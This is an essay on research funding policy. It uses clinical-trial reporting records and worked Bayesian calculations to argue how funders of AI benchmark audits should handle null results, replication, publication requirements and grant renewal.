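DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of them, and for 40.9% on time. Companies did better than other sponsors, and US government bodies did worst, with 31.4% on time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected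 over $4 billion but found no record of any fine.

The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the registry. It may have counted trials differently from DeVito and colleagues, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The FDA also said it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex Pharma received letters in October.

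The few threats the FDA has made seem to have worked. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes the FDA's first formal notice, sent to Acceleron Pharma in 2021. The company had published the results of a cancer trial behind a paywall two years earlier, but it added them to the registry only when the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen received a similar warning and posted its missing results within the 30-day deadline. Two companies are a small sample, and the FDA chose which ones to pursue.

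The Bennett Institute at Oxford publishes the compliance data that the FDA doesn't. Its tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by sponsor and how many days late each one is. A funder of 20 audits could list overdue reports the same way on a single page. Publicity alone may not achieve much, though. DeVito and colleagues had described their tracker by early 2018, but the share of trials reported on time stopped rising that July.

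They also found that the sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time. Most audit teams are small and new to reporting results, so a funder should expect late reports unless it helps with the writing and sends reminders.

#### Review before the results

A funder can use registered reports without a journal. It can ask two outsiders to read the protocol before the team judges any items, and promise to publish the report if the team follows the protocol. The outsiders can then object to a small sample or a vague definition of a fault while it is still easy to fix. They are also likely to judge the method more fairly, since they can't yet know whether they will like the results.

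The review would delay the audit by perhaps two weeks. It also won't help if the team finds nothing and never writes up the result, which was the main problem at TESS. Franco and colleagues therefore recommend combining early review with incentives to write up results, and suggest funders could penalise researchers who don't.

#### Money for writing up, and a payment held back

The HTA programme's contracts require researchers to submit a full report, and the programme withholds part of the money until the report arrives. Turner and colleagues found that 98% of the projects it commissioned after 2002 had a report published or forthcoming in the programme's journal, compared with 94% of earlier projects.

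In a 2013 letter to the BMJ, *Re: All trials must be registered and the results published*, Krishna Chinthapalli attributed the high publication rate to the contract and the withheld money. That may be right, but the programme also chose questions that mattered to doctors and helped struggling projects. Turner and colleagues worked for the body that ran the programme, but their count is probably reliable because anybody can look up a published report. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell which of the rules produced the high rate.

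Research backed by other funders is published less often, although the figures count different things. *Time to publication for NIHR HTA programme-funded research* (Chinnery, Young and colleagues, 2013) compares HTA's record with an earlier study of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. *Italian program for independent research on drugs* and Scimex's *Is our public research money well spent?* give publication rates for funders in Italy and New Zealand.

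| Funder | Share published | What counted as publication |
|---|---|---|
| HTA (trials and other new studies) | 92.9% | A report in its own journal or an article elsewhere |
| US National Institutes of Health (trials) | 68% | A journal article |
| Italian programme for drug research | Almost two thirds | An article in an indexed journal |
| Health Research Council of New Zealand | 87% | An article, online report or conference abstract |

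A funder of audits can easily copy HTA's contract. The invented grant already includes a budget line for writing and holds back the last $12,000 until the report is public. The final payment has to depend on publication, not just on the funder receiving a report. According to Chinthapalli, the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, held back 10% of its grants until it received a final report but didn't require researchers to publish it, so the funder learned what happened but others might not.

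#### A repository

The team needs somewhere to publish that won't reject its work for a null result. Chinnery and colleagues found that 92.9% of HTA's primary research projects had published somewhere, but only 62.6% had an article in an outside journal. The second figure is probably too low, because researchers didn't tell the programme about all their articles. Still, many of the studies would have been hard to find without HTA's own journal. Trials published only in HTA's journal also tended to have weaker statistical evidence of an effect than those also published in outside journals.

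Running a full scientific journal would be too slow and expensive for most funders of AI audits. Health Technology Assessment (HTA) reports average about 50,000 words, and half of HTA's primary research projects had published nothing anywhere 23 months after they ended. Developers may have moved on to other benchmarks by then. An audit funder can instead use an existing public archive that gives each file a permanent address and a date. The archive should keep the protocol, verdicts, report and any corrections together, and keep them available even if the audit team breaks up.

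### How much a null result should change a funder's mind

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a benchmark is seriously flawed. It pays for an audit that catches 80% of such flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound benchmarks. (These figures are invented.) Among 1,000 such benchmarks, 300 would be flawed, and the audits would miss 60 of them. The audits would also correctly find nothing wrong with 665 of the 700 sound benchmarks. Of the 725 null results, 60, or about 8%, would be for flawed benchmarks.

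An audit that catches only 30% of serious flaws would miss 210 of the 300. Its null results would cover 210 flawed benchmarks and 665 sound ones, so a null result would lower the chance of a serious flaw only from 30% to 24%.

The general formula is

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{null})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

where $p$ is the chance of a serious flaw before the audit, $s$ is the share of such flaws that the audit catches, and $a$ is the share of sound benchmarks that it wrongly calls flawed.

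| | After one null result | After two independent null results | After an adverse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit catches 80% of serious flaws | 8% | 2% | 87% |
| Audit catches 30% of serious flaws | 24% | 19% | 72% |

Five null results from independent weak audits would lower the chance of a flaw to about 8%, the same as one null result from a strong audit. If the benchmark were sound, the five audits would also raise at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. And they would rarely be independent. If every team uses the same definition of a fault, they will all miss the same kinds, and the fifth null result will add almost nothing to the first.

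The answer also depends on the funder's starting estimate. If the funder initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 60%, a null result from the strong audit would lower it to 24%. The funder should write down its starting estimate before it sees the result, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that supports what it already wanted to do.

The sample size and the reviewers' success at finding planted faults help to estimate $s$, but neither covers faults that nobody thought to look for. It is safer to use a range, such as 50% to 80%, and see whether the decision changes across that range.

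### Stopping, replicating or paying for a stronger test

Another audit is worth buying if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its price and the expected cost of a false alarm:

$$p\,s\,L > C + (1-p)\,a\,F$$

Here $L$ is the harm people avoid by learning of a serious flaw, $C$ is the price of the audit, and $F$ is the loss from a false alarm, such as developers abandoning a sound benchmark. The formula assumes that people keep using the benchmark after a null result and stop after an adverse one.

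Suppose that $L$ is $1 million, $F$ is $100,000, and an audit that catches 80% of serious flaws costs $120,000. The audit is then worth buying when the chance of a serious flaw is above about 16%. If the chance is 30%, the funder should buy it. A null result lowers the chance to 8%, so the funder should not buy a second audit.

If the first audit was the weak one, the chance is still 24%, and the funder should pay for the strong audit, which is then worth about $68,000 more than it costs. A second weak audit at $60,000 would be worth only about $8,000 more than it costs, even if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

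Replication makes sense when more depends on the benchmark. If developers used it to decide whether to release a model, $L$ might be $5 million, and the threshold would fall to about 3%. A funder who put the chance at 8% should then pay for a second strong audit. If that audit also found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2%, and the funder could stop.

This holds only if the second audit can find flaws that the first one missed. If a new team repeated the same method and found only 20% of the remaining flaws, the threshold would rise to about 12%, and the replication would no longer be worth its cost. The second team should therefore use a different method, perhaps writing its own unsafe responses and checking which ones pass the scoring rules.

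Nobody can estimate $L$ precisely, so a careful funder will try several values. But even rough estimates can prevent the common mistake of treating every null result as conclusive, or every one as a reason to try again.

Reviewing the other 452 items would cost the invented team about $136,000. Even by the team's most pessimistic estimate, probably no more than 12 of them are faulty. The funder would do more good by spending the money on what the team didn't check, such as whether models have memorised the items or whether the scores predict behaviour in real use.

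A null result about a model's abilities goes out of date faster than one about a fixed set of items. A new version of the model, or a better way of eliciting its abilities, raises the chance that a dangerous ability is present, so the funder should then redo the calculation.

An adverse result usually doesn't require another full audit. If the team found 13 faulty items, an outsider could check all of them in about 20 hours, for around $2,000.

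### Renewing the team's grant

Funding another audit of the same benchmark and funding the same team again are separate decisions. Another audit may be unnecessary after a good team's null result, if nothing worth checking remains, but a careless team's null result can leave the original question unanswered.

Dropping any team that finds no serious flaws in two audits in a row would penalize careful teams more than careless ones. If 30% of benchmarks are flawed, a team that catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly condemns only 5% of the sound ones will get a null result 72.5% of the time, so the rule would drop it 53% of the time. A careless team that caught as many flaws but also condemned half of the sound benchmarks would lose its grant only 17% of the time. Teams would soon learn that they could protect their grants by condemning more benchmarks.

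An evaluation's findings are some evidence of the team's skill. A team that catches 80% of serious flaws is about twice as likely to report an adverse result as one that catches 30%, if both have the same low rate of false alarms. But planted faults are a much better test. If the two teams catch planted faults at those same rates, the better team is about 200 times as likely to score eight out of ten. A funder that has this score learns little more about the team's skill from its headline finding.

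The funder should also ask whether the team followed its protocol and explained any departures, whether an outsider can understand its reasons, whether it published on time, and whether it treated the maker's objections fairly. An outside reviewer can read the file with the fault counts removed and recommend for or against renewal before seeing the result. Some of the reasons will reveal the result, but a recommendation already on record is harder to change if the result turns out to be uninteresting.

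A funder that still prefers to spend where flaws are more likely can choose a more doubtful benchmark for the next audit. If the hypothetical team's work passes the review, the funder should offer it another $120,000 to audit that benchmark.
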